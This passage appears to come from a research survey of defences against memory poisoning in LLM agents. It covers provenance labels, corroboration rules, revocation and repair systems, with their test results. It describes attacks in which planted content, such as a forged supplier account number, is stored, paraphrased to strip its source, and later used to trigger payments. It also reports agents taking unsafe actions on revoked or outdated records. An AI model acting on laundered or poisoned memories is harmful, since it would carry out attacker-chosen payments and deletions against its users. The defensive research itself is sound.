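The Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF), the design proposed in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, applies this discipline to an agent's notes. It stores each memory as a record with six fields:

$$m = (c, s, \tau, h, r, e)$$

The model writes only the content, $c$. The runtime fills in the rest from its own event log: the source $s$, the trust level $\tau$, the history of transformations $h$, the risk labels $r$, and a flag $e$ that marks anything derived from outside observations. There are six trust levels:

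$$\text{unknown} < \text{external} < \text{trusted tool} < \text{user history} < \text{user-confirmed} < \text{system}$$

A memory can contain several claims, and PPMF limits the authority of each one separately. If $q$ is a claim in memory $m$, and $\operatorname{supp}(q)$ is the set of observations $o_i$ that support it, then

$$\operatorname{auth}(q,m) \preceq \min\{\operatorname{auth}(o_i) : o_i \in \operatorname{supp}(q)\}.$$

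A claim has no more authority than its least trusted supporting source, unless the platform itself has recorded an endorsement for the same user, target, class of risk and scope.

Suppose the user has confirmed a note saying to pay the supplier within 30 days. The agent merges it with the emailed account number, and the new note reads, "Pay within 30 days to the account ending 4471." The payment terms come only from the confirmed note and the number only from the email, so

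$$\operatorname{auth}(\text{terms}) = \text{user-confirmed}, \qquad \operatorname{auth}(\text{account}) = \text{external}.$$

If the runtime cannot tell which source supplied which claim, it has to count both sources as support for both claims. Everything in the merged note then falls to

$$\min(\text{user-confirmed}, \text{external}) = \text{external},$$

including the terms that the user confirmed. In either case, the account number stays external however the agent words the note.

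The label only matters if the runtime can connect it to an action. When the model proposes a tool call, PPMF uses ordinary code to find the memories that support the call's arguments. It starts with any memory identifiers that the call cites. If there are none, it converts accounts, web addresses, file names and similar arguments to a standard form, then searches the memories' metadata for the same target. Exact matches take priority over aliases. When several memories match, the least trusted one sets the trust level. When a match is partial, ambiguous or missing, PPMF counts every retrieved memory as support, so one outside note among them is enough to block a payment. A confirmed note about a different supplier does not raise the trust level of a payment to the new account.

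PPMF then compares the resulting trust level with the level that the action requires:

| Action risk | Examples | Minimum trust |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Search, retrieve, inspect a page | External |
| Navigate | Open a saved workflow, go to an account | User history |
| Outside effect | Post, send an email, delete a file | User-confirmed |
| Purchase | Check out, book, pay | User-confirmed |
| Credential | Change a password or secret | User-confirmed |

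The agent may therefore read the merged note and tell the user what it contains, but it may not pay the account until the user confirms it. Data from a trusted tool would not be enough for a payment either. A tool's output also gets the trust level of the tool or of the data it received, whichever is lowest, which blocks the second laundering route.

In the test of PPMF, an agent first saved memories of hostile content, then retrieved them during a later task in which the attacker's action was unauthorised. The table shows how often that action went ahead.

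| Attack cases | No defence | Content filter | PPMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 synthetic cases | 93.3% | 20.0% | 0% |
| 30 cases with indirect or split wording | 93.3% | 93.3% | 0% |
| 96 cases built on AgentDojo | 49.0% | 28.1% | 0% |
| 20 cases in a web sandbox | 100% | 30.0% | 0% |
| 629 cases from recorded agent runs | 100% | 51.8% | 0% |

PPMF also allowed every legitimate action that the user had confirmed. The content filter blocked all of those actions in the web sandbox. None of the 629 attempts in the last row succeeded, so the true success rate for attacks like those is probably below 0.5%.

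The defense needed both the labels and the gate. When the researchers asked Qwen2.5-3B to mention sources in its summaries but left out the gate, 96.7% of the synthetic attacks succeeded. The gate, when used with ordinary summaries that had no reliable provenance, blocked every attack but also blocked every confirmed action.

### Two independent sources

PPMF uses a recorded confirmation to make outside information usable for a payment. Louck's design, TMA-NM (*Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable*), offers another way to do this. It is the stricter defence that Li and colleagues compared with SAFE-Mem.

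TMA-NM fixes a memory's authority when the runtime writes it, based on the channel it came through. Content from the user or a trusted tool may support an action, the agent's own notes may inform an answer, and untrusted outside content cannot support any action. Anything the agent derives from untrusted content is also labeled untrusted. The same applies to a tool's output if any of the tool's inputs were untrusted, because the runtime usually cannot track how the tool used them. Under this rule, the whole merged supplier note would be untrusted.

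When the agent proposes a consequential action, TMA-NM follows these steps:

1. Take the value that matters for security, such as the payee, the account number or the setting to change.
2. Find any retrieved untrusted memories that push that value. If there are none, allow the action.
3. Otherwise, count the independent trusted parties that vouch for the value. If there are at least two, raise the trust of those memories and allow the action.
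4. If there are fewer than two, look for a fresh authorisation from the user for this exact action. If there is one, use it up and allow the action.
5. Otherwise, refuse.

The company's supplier register and a checking service run by the bank could together confirm the new account number, but two copies of the email could not, because only trusted parties count. The parties must also have separate cryptographic identities, belong to different administrative domains and share no upstream source of data, so two services from the same vendor count as one. Louck compares the rule to separation of duty, the principle from Clark and Wilson's 1987 work on commercial security that no one person should control every step of a sensitive transaction.

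Louck supports the design with three theorems about a small formal model of an agent's memory. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two trusted parties. A *model checker*, a program that explores every state a model can reach, searched for states where untrusted content had caused an action without corroboration or the user's authorisation.

The first theorem is that security fails in the model when a gate relies on a memory's wording, or on a link to its source that laundering can break. The checker found an attack that gets past such gates: the agent saves untrusted content, paraphrases it and then acts on the paraphrase. The second theorem is that security also fails in the model when the runtime does not fix a memory's origin as the memory is written. The third is that the full design is secure in the model, because none of its 3,270 reachable states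 contains a forbidden action.

That exhaustive check covers only three slots and two sessions, but a real agent may have thousands of memories. To extend the result, Louck wrote an *invariant*, a condition that should remain true after every step. The checker started from every state that satisfied the invariant, including states no real run would reach, and confirmed that no single step could break it.

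Louck argues by hand that the same holds for any number of memories and sessions, and leaves a fully mechanised proof to future work. Writing only fills empty slots. Paraphrasing changes only the text and links, which the gate doesn't read. Raising a memory's trust requires two independent parties, and the step that carries out an action can run only if the security condition holds. The argument is persuasive, largely because the gate enforces the very property that Louck wants to prove. It adds some assurance that no other operation in the model can undo that protection.

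In tests on eight models, direct attacks on an undefended agent succeeded 84% of the time, and attacks through the three laundering routes succeeded 68% of the time on average. With TMA-NM, no attack succeeded in 192 attempts per route, and the agent still carried out every legitimate action that had two independent sources. Louck also ran TMA-NM on Mem0, a production memory framework that rewrites notes as it saves them. The attack success rate fell from 50.0% to zero in 96 runs, because the runtime kept the origin labels in its own record, where Mem0 could not rewrite them.

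A second experiment tested the two main parts of the design separately. Without origin binding, attacks succeeded as often as they did against an undefended agent. Without the corroboration rule, attacks still failed, but the agent completed 77% of tasks instead of 96%, because legitimate outside information could no longer support an action.

### Weighing how much each source contributed

TMA-NM's inheritance rule is coarse. A note about payment terms could become untrusted because an unrelated web page was among the material the agent used to write it. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, offer a way to be more selective. Their system records a link from each memory in the model's context to any new memory that the agent writes, and gives the link a weight between 0 and 1. The new memory's label is then

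$$\operatorname{trust}(c) = \max_{p \in P_c} \mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \tau] \cdot \operatorname{trust}(p).$$

Here $P_c$ is the set of parents of memory $c$, $w(p,c)$ is the weight of the link from parent $p$, and $\tau$ is a threshold, whereas in PPMF $\tau$ was a trust level. The scale runs from 0 for trusted content to 3 for external content, so taking the maximum selects the least trusted parent whose link weight exceeds the threshold. MemLineage also signs each record, so nobody without the writer's key can change a label undetected.

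Coarse labelling is a special case in which every link has a weight of 1. Alternatively, a second language model can estimate how much each parent influenced the new text. Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label persists through any number of rewrites as long as every link's weight stays above the threshold.

The proviso matters because repeated rewriting can remove the label. In one simulation, the judge's score starts at 0.9 for the first rewrite and falls by 30% with each later one. The third link then has a weight of $0.9 \times 0.7^2 = 0.441$, and the fifth has a weight of $0.9 \times 0.7^4 \approx 0.216$. With a threshold of 0.3, the label survives three rewrites but not five. By default, MemLineage treats a memory with no link above the threshold as trusted, so the supplier's number could become trusted just because the agent had summarised it often enough.

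An attacker could also try to make the outside source look unimportant. In another test with the same threshold, a forbidden action went ahead when the outside source had a weight of 0.2 but not 0.5. Stricter settings closed these gaps, but refusing sensitive actions based on memories with no recorded parent also blocked a reminder that the user had given the agent directly.

In its main results, MemLineage used coarse labels and stopped all three kinds of attack tested. There is much less evidence for the estimated weights, because the experiments used scripted scores instead of a real judge.

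MemLineage's other refinement looks more promising. For each argument of a tool, a policy lists the kinds of source that may supply it. A trusted bill may supply a payment's recipient, for instance, but an outside to-do list may not. Ouyang and Hou tried this on 13 legitimate actions whose context mixed trusted and untrusted material. A gate that judged the context as a whole refused all 13. With rules for individual arguments, the system blocked every value the attacker had supplied and still completed nine of the actions, sometimes by substituting a value from a trusted source. Restricting which arguments a source may fill seems safer than estimating how much the source influenced a summary.

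### Confirming the exact value

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) avoids having to measure influence by hiding untrusted memory from the main model. A second model, which has no tools, searches that memory. The main model receives only a *handle*, a reference that it can pass to a tool without reading the content behind it. It receives a handle even when the search finds nothing, so the handle doesn't reveal whether the search succeeded.

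In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to look up a dentist, and one of the web pages it finds contains a planted instruction. PerMIT stores the pages as untrusted and returns only an acknowledgement to the main model. In a later session, the user asks the agent to email the dentist's number to a relative. The agent calls the email tool with the relative's address, which the user has just typed, and a handle for the number. The address can pass without review, but the handle triggers a gate that shows a reviewer the exact text the handle refers to, the source of that text and the tool that will receive it. The reviewer can accept the text if it is the phone number or reject it if it is the planted instruction.

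After acceptance, PerMIT creates a trusted copy of the exact text for use with that tool. The original stays untrusted, so if the agent summarises it again, the new summary is untrusted too. The agent can reuse the confirmed number with the email tool, but needs a new confirmation to use it with another sensitive tool.

Jiang and colleagues prove two properties of this arrangement. *Action Integrity* means that every argument reaching a sensitive tool is either text the user typed or text the user accepted, character for character, for that tool. *Reasoning Integrity* compares two runs that have the same starting view, the same typed input and the same random choices, but different hidden memory. If $D_i$ is the complete record of what the gate displayed and what the reviewer decided in run $i$, and $B_i$ is the main model's behaviour in that run, then

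$$D_1 = D_2 \implies B_1 = B_2.$$

In words, if the displays and decisions are identical, the hidden text has made no difference to what the agent did.

Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified both properties for runs of any length with a single user. This goes further than the exhaustive check of TMA-NM's small model. The Lean proofs do not cover PerMIT's system for sharing memories between users, or the full integration of batched requests, for which Jiang and colleagues give ordinary written proofs. They also do not show that a company's software matches the formal model.

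The researchers also tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which planted content stays dormant until a later session. With ordinary retrieval and no defence, up to 80% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With PerMIT, no attacks succeeded when a language model reviewed the confirmations, and only 0–10% succeeded when the gate accepted everything. Most of the protection in this test therefore seems to come from keeping the hostile text away from the main model rather than from the reviewers.

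The confirmation does not tie the value to a particular task, date or set of other arguments, so the agent could reuse an approved account number in a different payment. It also records the user's approval without checking that the value is correct, so Action Integrity would still hold if the user accepted a forged account number.

### When the labels or the witnesses are wrong

All of these guarantees depend on conditions that the designs cannot enforce themselves. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (2026), a separate proposal for checking changes to an agent's state, identifies the main condition for each of two systems. MemLineage has to retain sufficiently strong links, and TMA-NM needs correct origin labels.

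A missing label does less damage than a wrong one. In tests of PPMF, removing the provenance from 20% of records let no attacks succeed, but the agent completed only 81.4% of the legitimate actions. When 10% of the confirmations were forged instead, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. Marking 10% of risky actions as harmless raised the figure to 11.2%. PPMF treats missing information as untrusted, but it cannot detect a false entry in records it assumes are sound.

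Correct labelling depends on every part of the runtime that handles the text. In the five coding agents that failed Dabirsiaghi's test, the software discarded the record of who wrote each message before the model wrote its summary. Telling the model to ignore embedded commands stopped only 13–25% of the laundering. Code that compared the summary's claims about the user with the user's real messages caught 77%, and wrongly downgraded 2% of legitimate content. Keeping authorship in a separate field avoids the problem altogether.

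Even a correct origin label can mislead if the surrounding conversation has changed. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) notes that binding origin alone does not detect when the runtime has replayed, reordered or left out a user's message. Suppose the user writes "pay the new account", then "wait until I have phoned them". If the summary drops the second message, the first still has a genuine label. The paper's gate therefore requires all the user's messages from the session, complete and in their original order.

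Corroboration has a similar weakness, which Louck tested by letting an attacker take control of trusted parties. With a threshold of two, compromising one party was not enough, but compromising two independent parties let 67% of attacks through. Raising the threshold to three stopped those attacks. Two compromised parties that shared a domain also got past a simple count 67% of the time, but TMA-NM's check for shared domains reduced this to zero. That check needs an accurate record of who depends on whom, and a company may not know that two apparently separate services draw on the same database. Louck gives no figures on how often two independent sources are available for routine actions. When they aren't, the user has to confirm.

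Ordinary bugs can also inflate the count. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), an account of putting a memory system into production, reports that an early version counted a supporting item twice whenever the model repeated the item's number during a merge. Another version rebuilt each merged record from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped any provenance not on the list. An automated test now checks that the total support is the same before and after each merge.

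PerMIT's shared memory extends corroboration by making a note usable without further review once enough people have endorsed it. Each identity counts once, and a panel of later users settles disputes. At the reviewer accuracy Jiang and colleagues assumed, a poisoned note has at most a 0.896% chance of gaining that status per attempt. Requiring more endorsements lowers the risk only up to a point, because a mistaken panel can still clear a disputed note. In their simulations, the risk also rose when reviewers tended to make the same mistakes, as copies of one language model might.

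Comparisons between defences need particular caution, because researchers proposing a new system usually built the versions of rival systems they compared it with. Louck's benchmark includes a stand-in for CaMeL and FIDES, two systems that control how untrusted data moves through an agent's run. The stand-in treats everything in long-term memory as trusted, so it had little chance of stopping a poisoned memory. Jiang and colleagues point out that its failures apply to that configuration and do not show that every deployment of CaMeL or FIDES would fail. The PPMF researchers ran neither system.

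Louck assumed that laundering can break the link between a note and its source, and in that test a stand-in for MemLineage let through 47% of laundering attacks. MemLineage's coarse setting links a new note to everything the agent has just retrieved, and in Ouyang and Hou's own tests the untrusted label remained after summarization. The results differ mainly because the researchers assumed different things about whether the runtime would record the link. TMA-NM needs much the same information to identify a note that came from untrusted content.

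Li and colleagues tested TMA-NM independently of its designer, Louck, but they were comparing it with their own system, SAFE-Mem. A few attacks got past TMA-NM, compared with none in Louck's tests. However, Li and colleagues also counted answers that endorsed the poisoned content, while Louck's guarantee covers only actions.

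## Checking whether a stored finding still holds

If a gate checks only provenance, it will approve a payment to an account that the supplier confirmed in the spring but closed in the autumn. To stop that payment, the runtime must also check the finding's status when the agent uses the note.

Researchers have no standard name for this property. *Toward a Compositional Knowledge Architecture for a Shared Organizational Cortex* (Miracle, Georgiou and colleagues, 2026) calls it "standing". *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) refers to revocation and validity at retrieval time. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "lifecycle state", which can be current, stale or superseded.

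### Five states and the moves between them

Miracle and colleagues set out a full set of rules for an organisation's shared memory. The memory holds single statements, each taken from one document, and *claims*, which are conclusions drawn from several statements. "Pay the March invoice to the account ending 4471" would be a claim, because it combines an invoice with an email about the account. Every claim is in one of five states:

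| State | How a claim gets there | What the agent may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The system or a user writes it | Retrieve it, at a lower rank |
| Accepted | A user accepts it, or it meets the conditions for automatic acceptance | Retrieve it at its normal rank |
| Contested | The system finds a live claim that contradicts it | Retrieve it at a lower rank, with the conflict shown |
| Retracted | It loses all its support, or a user rejects it | Nothing; the system keeps it for audit |
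| Superseded | The system or a user writes a revised claim to replace it | Reach it through its successor, but not by ordinary search |

A claim can be accepted automatically only if at least one line of support draws on two or more documents, all the evidence in that line still stands, a search for contradictions has found none, and the claim has never been retracted. A thief could meet the two-document condition by forging both the email and the invoice. TMA-NM's requirement of independent trusted parties is much stricter. An organisation can turn automatic acceptance off and have a person decide every time.

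A contested claim returns to its earlier state when the competing claim no longer holds or when a user marks the conflict as spurious. A claim that lost its support returns to the proposed state if the support comes back, but from then on only a person can accept it. New support does not restore a claim that a user rejected.

The same news can affect a stored claim differently depending on who reports it. If the supplier corrects its own email, the correction supersedes the old statement, so the payment claim loses its support and becomes retracted. If a bank reports that the account belongs to someone else, the claim becomes contested, because two sources now disagree and the system has no rule for choosing between them.

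These states control what a search returns, but a payment needs a stricter rule because an agent can retrieve a proposed claim and act on it. MemTX has a separate action-safe state for this reason. The system updates states in batches, initially every five minutes, so a payment made between batches could rely on a claim that has already lost its support. A payment gate should recompute the claim's status instead of reading the last stored value.

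Whether an old record is usable also depends on the question. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* gives the example of a user who changed when they took a medicine. The earlier times are the wrong answer to "when do I take it now?" but are needed to answer "how has my timing changed?" *PACMI* (2026), a design for withdrawing outdated memories, concludes that retracting a record should not delete it.

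People do not always agree on a record's lifecycle state. Two annotators labelled 207 pairs of records and queries for *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context*. Their agreement was 0.67 on lifecycle state and 0.98 on whose record it was, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Software that assigns these states will probably make mistakes on the same cases.

### How a change reaches the conclusions that depend on it

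Agents mostly act on conclusions, and a conclusion is only as good as the weakest premise it needs. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, turn this into a formula for checking an agent's finished work. They order the possible statuses as

$$\text{refuted} < \text{unverified} < \text{partial} < \text{verified},$$

where "partial" means that some checks passed and the verifier had no way to run the others. A claim $c$ in the middle of an argument then has the status

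$$v(c) = \min\Big(v_{\text{loc}}(c),\ \min_{c' \to c} v(c')\Big).$$

Here $v_{\text{loc}}(c)$ is the result of the claim's own checks, and $c'$ runs over the claims it relies on. Suppose the proposal to pay the supplier relies on an amount, a due date and an account number. If the amount and the date are verified but the account number is not, then

$$v(\text{payment}) = \min(\text{verified},\ \text{verified},\ \text{verified},\ \text{unverified}) = \text{unverified},$$

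even if the proposal passes its own checks, which give the first term.

The formula exempts the final claim, that the finished work meets the task's requirements, because the verifier tests the work itself. A faulty step in the agent's reasoning removes one argument for the result but doesn't refute it. The exemption isn't justified for a gate that checks a proposed payment, because the payment has no result to test yet.

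A conclusion may also have several independent lines of support. Miracle and colleagues handle this with a method from Jon Doyle's *truth maintenance system* of 1979, a program that stored the reasons for each belief and withdrew the belief when its reasons failed. If $J(c)$ is the set of justifications for a claim, and each justification $j$ is a set of premises $a$, then

$$\operatorname{supp}(c) = \bigvee_{j \in J(c)}\ \bigwedge_{a \in j} \operatorname{supp}(a).$$

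The formula requires at least one justification to have all its premises intact. If the account number is supported by an email and a phone call together, and separately by the bank's register, it still holds if the email is lost. The formula does not apply if a user has rejected the claim or a newer claim has replaced it.

Miracle and colleagues pass a loss of support on to dependent claims but do not pass on a dispute, so a claim can still be accepted when one it depends on is contested. This keeps one disagreement from casting doubt on much of an organisation's memory. It seems the wrong choice for a payment, because the instruction to pay could stay accepted while two sources disagree about the account. The weakest-premise rule is safer for consequential actions.

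*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when an agent's memory doesn't link conclusions to their premises. In one of its simulated histories, an agent checks a software library before publishing it. The library passes because a model it uses passes, and the model passes because the key that signed it is valid. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that the key has been revoked. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish the library. The agent finds its old note that the library passed, which was true when it was written, and publishes the library.

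The notice names only the key and the request names only the library, so a search for one is unlikely to return the other. Across 60 simulated histories, the agent had to decide on 1,364 items that were failing because of something they depended on. When its memory stored facts separately, it published 844 of them (62%). The rate rose from 55% when the failure was one step away to 71% when it was three or more steps away.

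Wang and colleagues' remedy, Tether, adds one field to each stored verdict, listing the exact versions of the items it was derived from. The model fills in the field when it records the verdict, while the relevant documents are still in view. Whenever the agent reads its memory, ordinary code follows the links through the whole store. If anything upstream has failed or has a newer version, the code shows the verdict as unsettled, and the agent has to check it again. The code doesn't mark the verdict as false, because a conclusion may still be true when one of its premises fails.

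With Tether, the agent published four of the 1,364 failing items (0.3%) and made 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. A cruder rule that invalidated every old verdict after any failure was just as safe for these items but needed 32% more checks than Tether. Because Tether reacts to any newer version, it withdrew 9.6% of the passing verdicts that were still sound, which led to some unnecessary checks.

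Following the links takes almost no time, but recording them is harder. *Grounded Continuation* (2026), a verifier for long conversations, found every affected conclusion, including indirect ones, in under a microsecond when the researchers supplied the correct dependencies. With Tether, the share of failing items published rose to 9.4% when the user stated a relationship one session before the check that depended on it, and to 22.1% when the relationship came two sessions after the check. The agent published 1 of 370 failing items whose chain of links was complete, and 40 of 81 where a link was missing. A weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, missed more links and more failures, and published 30% of failing items. Wang and colleagues recommend that an agent with incomplete links verify everything if even one bad publication would be unacceptable.

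A system that guesses at dependencies can also withdraw findings that still hold. *TRACE* (2026), a design for memory shared between agents, applies explicit revocations directly but verifies implied ones first. A scanner proposes pairs of statements that may conflict, and a verifier checks the original observations to decide whether the later statement rules out using the earlier one. For example, a confirmed change of destination can invalidate a recommendation made for the old destination, but a later conversation about trains does not invalidate a travel itinerary.

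### Observed evidence and the agent's own assertions

Verifying a finding requires a standard for what counts as verification. An agent's stored note that "the supplier confirmed the account" might summarise a real telephone call or record the agent's guess about how a previous task ended, and either would look like evidence in memory.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates attested from asserted evidence in a system that judges whether an agent operating a computer has completed its task. *Attested* evidence is an observation of the task's state, such as a file's contents, a database record or a screenshot taken after the action. *Asserted* evidence is a record of what the agent intended or claimed, including its message that the task is complete. The verifier can use an assertion to decide where to look, but an assertion alone cannot establish that the agent met a requirement.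 The software that runs the verifier's tools labels evidence according to the tool call it executed, so the model cannot relabel a claim as an observation.

On a set of Android tasks, VeriCUA accepted 7.7% of failed runs as successes, compared with 15.4% for a model that judged the supplied observations in one pass. On desktop tasks the figures were 13.9% and 27.9%. Some of the improvement comes from VeriCUA leaving about a fifth of the cases undecided, which counted as rejections.

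*Agent-as-a-Verifier* also distinguishes *record* evidence, which comes from the log of the agent's tool calls, from *world* evidence, which comes from examining the present state of the files or system. Record evidence alone cannot show whether a requirement about the present state is met. In the supplier example, a log of last spring's telephone call is good evidence that the call took place and that the account was right then, but it cannot establish that the account is open today.

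Tether has a similar safeguard. The model that writes its memory may lower a verdict by reasoning from new information, but it may record a pass only when the checking tool has returned one.

### Revoked facts that still reach the agent

Many memory systems already keep old facts and mark them as invalid. Shen, Toyoda and Leung tested whether the mark has any effect. They gave each memory system an old policy that allowed something harmful and a current policy that prohibited it. In one scenario, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release. In another, it let the company send personal data to outside vendors. An agent then asked the memory an ordinary question and chose between a safe and an unsafe action.

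The researchers tested five systems, Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee, using nine scenarios, nine models and ten trials of each combination. In some runs they wrote the revocation mark themselves. In others they supplied plain text describing the change and left the system to work out that the old policy no longer applied. The failures took three forms:

- **The system never recorded the revocation.** Given plain text, mem0, langmem and cognee stored both policies and marked the old one in none of the nine scenarios.
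- **The system recorded the revocation but hid it.** Zep marked the old policy in six scenarios but left the mark out of the results it returned, so no application could filter on it.
- **The system exposed the mark but ignored it in searches.** Graphiti did this by default. So did mem0 after the researchers switched off a setting that normally hides expired records.

For the last group, Shen and colleagues could measure the whole path from a marked record to an action. Both systems returned the revoked policy in every combination of scenario and model, and ranked it above its replacement. The agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials, or 43.1%. When they restricted the search to records without a revocation mark, the number of unsafe actions fell to zero.

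The two runs of mem0 used identical data and differed only in whether expired records were returned or hidden. The unsafe action ended 42.1% of trials when expired records were returned and none when they were hidden. The problem therefore lay in how the system read its memory, not in keeping old records.

Changes made after the search helped less. Telling the agent to disregard superseded facts reduced the unsafe rate only from 43.1% to 37.2%, because the agent received the text of both policies without the marks and could not tell which was current. Filtering the chosen action reduced the rate to 18.1%, but the researchers had given the filter the text of the revoked policies, which a real deployment would not have. Rates for individual models ranged from 15% to 60%, with no clear relation to capability.

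A provenance check would not have caught any of this, because the revoked policy came from the company itself and its origin label was correct and trusted. PPMF and TMA-NM guard against outside content gaining authority it should not have, but they don't withdraw authority from an internal record that has been revoked.

For systems with no usable marks, Shen and colleagues built a guard that compares the returned facts and withholds the older of two that conflict. It prevented every unsafe action on mem0 when the policies had arrived as plain text. On Zep it caught only four of 14 revoked records, because Zep splits a policy into several facts and revokes only some of them. The guard also withheld some current facts, and on Graphiti and cognee the agents did slightly worse with it than with no defence. When two conflicting facts had no dates, an early version used the order of the search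 results to choose between them. On one system, it withheld a current policy and kept the revoked one, and the unsafe rate rose from 0% to 100%. The final version keeps both undated facts and reports the conflict.

Even an exact status filter can fail once the agent writes to memory. In an experiment on Graphiti, an agent acted on the revoked policy and then saved its decision as a new note, which passed the filter because it was not marked as revoked. When the researchers stored such notes directly, the next agent took the unsafe action in 71.6% of runs with the filter on, and an agent two steps later did so in 83.1%. The rates were between 7.5% and 12.8% when Graphiti processed the notes in its usual way, mainly because it discarded most of them. A link from each decision to the policy behind it, like the links in Tether, should let the runtime withdraw both together, but the researchers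 did not test this.

A second agent reviewing the first offers little protection if it reads the same memory. When the first agent chose the unsafe action, a reviewing agent given a separately worded question reached the same wrong answer in 96.3% of runs. Filtering what every agent read from memory reduced the unsafe rate to zero for all of them, as long as the filter was on from the start.

### Repair can remove good memories

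Another way to deal with a bad memory is to have the agent clean it up. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemSecBench* with 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. In each case, the agent first stored something harmful during an ordinary task. The researchers then copied the poisoned memory and gave the agent a neutral request to repair it, without naming the bad entry.

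The paper's opening example resembles the supplier example. A document gives payment instructions that are valid only until 30 June, the agent saves them without the date, and in July it sends a payment to an obsolete account. A good repair would remove the expired instructions and keep everything else the agent knows about the supplier.

On average, the agents removed or neutralised the harmful content in 86.3% of the poisoned cases. They kept all the harmless memories the case required in only 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. Measuring removal alone would therefore have made the repairs look far better than they were. For example, an agent that deletes the supplier's real payment terms along with a forged account number stops the theft but also loses information it needs.

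The results varied too widely for the average to describe any one system well. With the memory system A-MEM and the model GPT-5.5, repair succeeded fully in 93.3% of cases on the agent OpenClaw and in 24.0% on Hermes. Each combination ran each case only once. A language model graded most of the outcomes and agreed with human annotators about 91% of the time.

Marking one record as retracted avoids most of this collateral damage because it leaves the rest of the memory unchanged and lets a person reverse a mistake. But Shen and colleagues found that a mark protects the agent only if every search takes it into account.

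### StateWise: repairing the record behind an action

An agent with thousands of notes cannot verify them all before each action. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) checks only the notes that affect the agent's next action.

The study began with an audit of 100 sessions in which real users worked with coding agents. A model picked out 60 possible chains in which an old fact led to a later action despite evidence that the fact no longer applied. The researchers kept 40 after checking the cited messages and their order. In these cases, the outdated fact appeared to have led to a failed task, a correction by the user or an unsafe change. Because the causes are unconfirmed and most of the cases came from one family of agents, the audit shows that the problem occurs in practice but does not give a reliable rate.

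In the paper's main example, a coding agent has a stored note that a branch of a software project is unprotected. The project's policy has since changed. The agent proposes to overwrite the branch's history, which the new policy prohibits. StateWise pauses the proposal and takes these steps:

1. **Find the records that matter.** StateWise removes or changes one retrieved record, leaves everything else the same, and has the agent plan again. If the proposed action changes, the record is *decision-critical*.
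2. **Verify them.** It examines each record's source, age, scope and any conflicting evidence. If that does not settle the matter, it runs a read-only check of the system, or asks the developer when the record concerns the developer's wishes. The record ends up as valid, defective or unresolved.
3. **Repair the defective ones.** It replaces the outdated value within the scope that the evidence covers, and keeps the old record and the evidence as history. In the example, the note now states that the branch is protected.
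4. **Plan again.** With the corrected note, the agent proposes to open a request for others to review its changes.
5. **Check again.** StateWise compares the new proposal with the verified records, the safety rules and the agent's permissions. It stops if a check fails or if any decision-critical record is still unresolved.

In symbols, let $T$ be the task, $S$ the retrieved records, $P$ the planner and $a = P(T,S)$ the proposed action. If $I_r(S)$ is the same set of records with only $r$ removed or changed, the first step computes

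$$\Delta(r) = d\big(a,\ P(T, I_r(S))\big),$$

where $d$ compares the operation, target, arguments and scope of the two actions. A positive $\Delta(r)$ is evidence that the action depends on $r$. It does not show that $r$ is wrong, which is why verification is a separate step.

Peng and colleagues tested StateWise on 150 coding tasks. In 125 of them the right outcome was to act, and in 25 it was to stop. Each task depended on one target record, which the researchers could leave correct, corrupt or remove:

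| Condition | Correct and safe | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct record | 80.7% | 0% |
| Corrupted record | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Record removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Corrupted record, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

Removing the bad record prevented most of the harm but barely improved the agent's work, because the agent still lacked the fact it needed. StateWise did better than the agent with a correct record, probably because it also verifies the current state and checks the final action. In a comparison on another 150 cases, StateWise got 88.7% right. An agent that was only told to refresh its information got 42.0% right, and it refreshed in only 105 cases.

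Verification and repair account for most of the benefit. Removing verification lowered the share of correct outcomes by 78.7 percentage points, and removing lasting repair lowered it by 76.7. In both cases, the agent completed none of the tasks that required it to act. Removing either replanning or the final check lowered the share by only 2.7 points.

The corrections also lasted. In 32 sequences of four tasks, the researchers cleared everything except the memory between tasks. With StateWise, the agent completed all three later tasks correctly in 90.6% of the sequences, compared with 87.5% when the memory had been correct from the start and 0% when it stayed corrupted.

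These experiments had one defective record per case, simulated answers from the developer, and a suitable read-only check for most facts. Real memories may not meet these conditions. If two notes both record the branch as unprotected, removing either one may not change the proposed action, so neither will be identified as decision-critical. StateWise reduces this risk by also verifying records strongly linked to a risky action when the replanning test is inconclusive. Peng and colleagues list interacting records as a subject for further study. In the supplier's case, there may be no read-only check for a bank account, so StateWise would have to ask someone or stop.

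### SafeCommit: acting only when every plausible state is safe

StateWise tries to settle each important fact, while *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) addresses cases where some facts may stay uncertain. It lets an agent act only if the action would be safe in every state of the world that is still plausible. Otherwise the agent makes a *probe*, a low-risk check that could rule out a dangerous state, or it stops and defers to later evidence or to a person.

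In their example, a user asks an agent to delete temporary files and send a completion message. The agent's memory lists a certain directory as disposable and gives an approved address for the message. The directory contains recent files, and nobody has confirmed the address lately. Three states of the world are plausible:

- The directory is still temporary and the address is still valid, so both actions are safe.
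- Someone now uses the directory for shared results. Deleting it is unsafe, but sending the message is safe.
- The address is out of date or an attacker planted it, so sending the message is unsafe.

Let $W$ be the set of plausible states and $\Gamma(\omega)$ the set of actions that are safe in state $\omega$. The states that block an action $a$ are

$$U(a) = \{\omega \in W : a \notin \Gamma(\omega)\},$$

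and the agent may carry out $a$ only when $U(a)$ is empty. Here the shared-results state blocks the deletion and the bad-address state blocks the message, so the agent can do neither yet.

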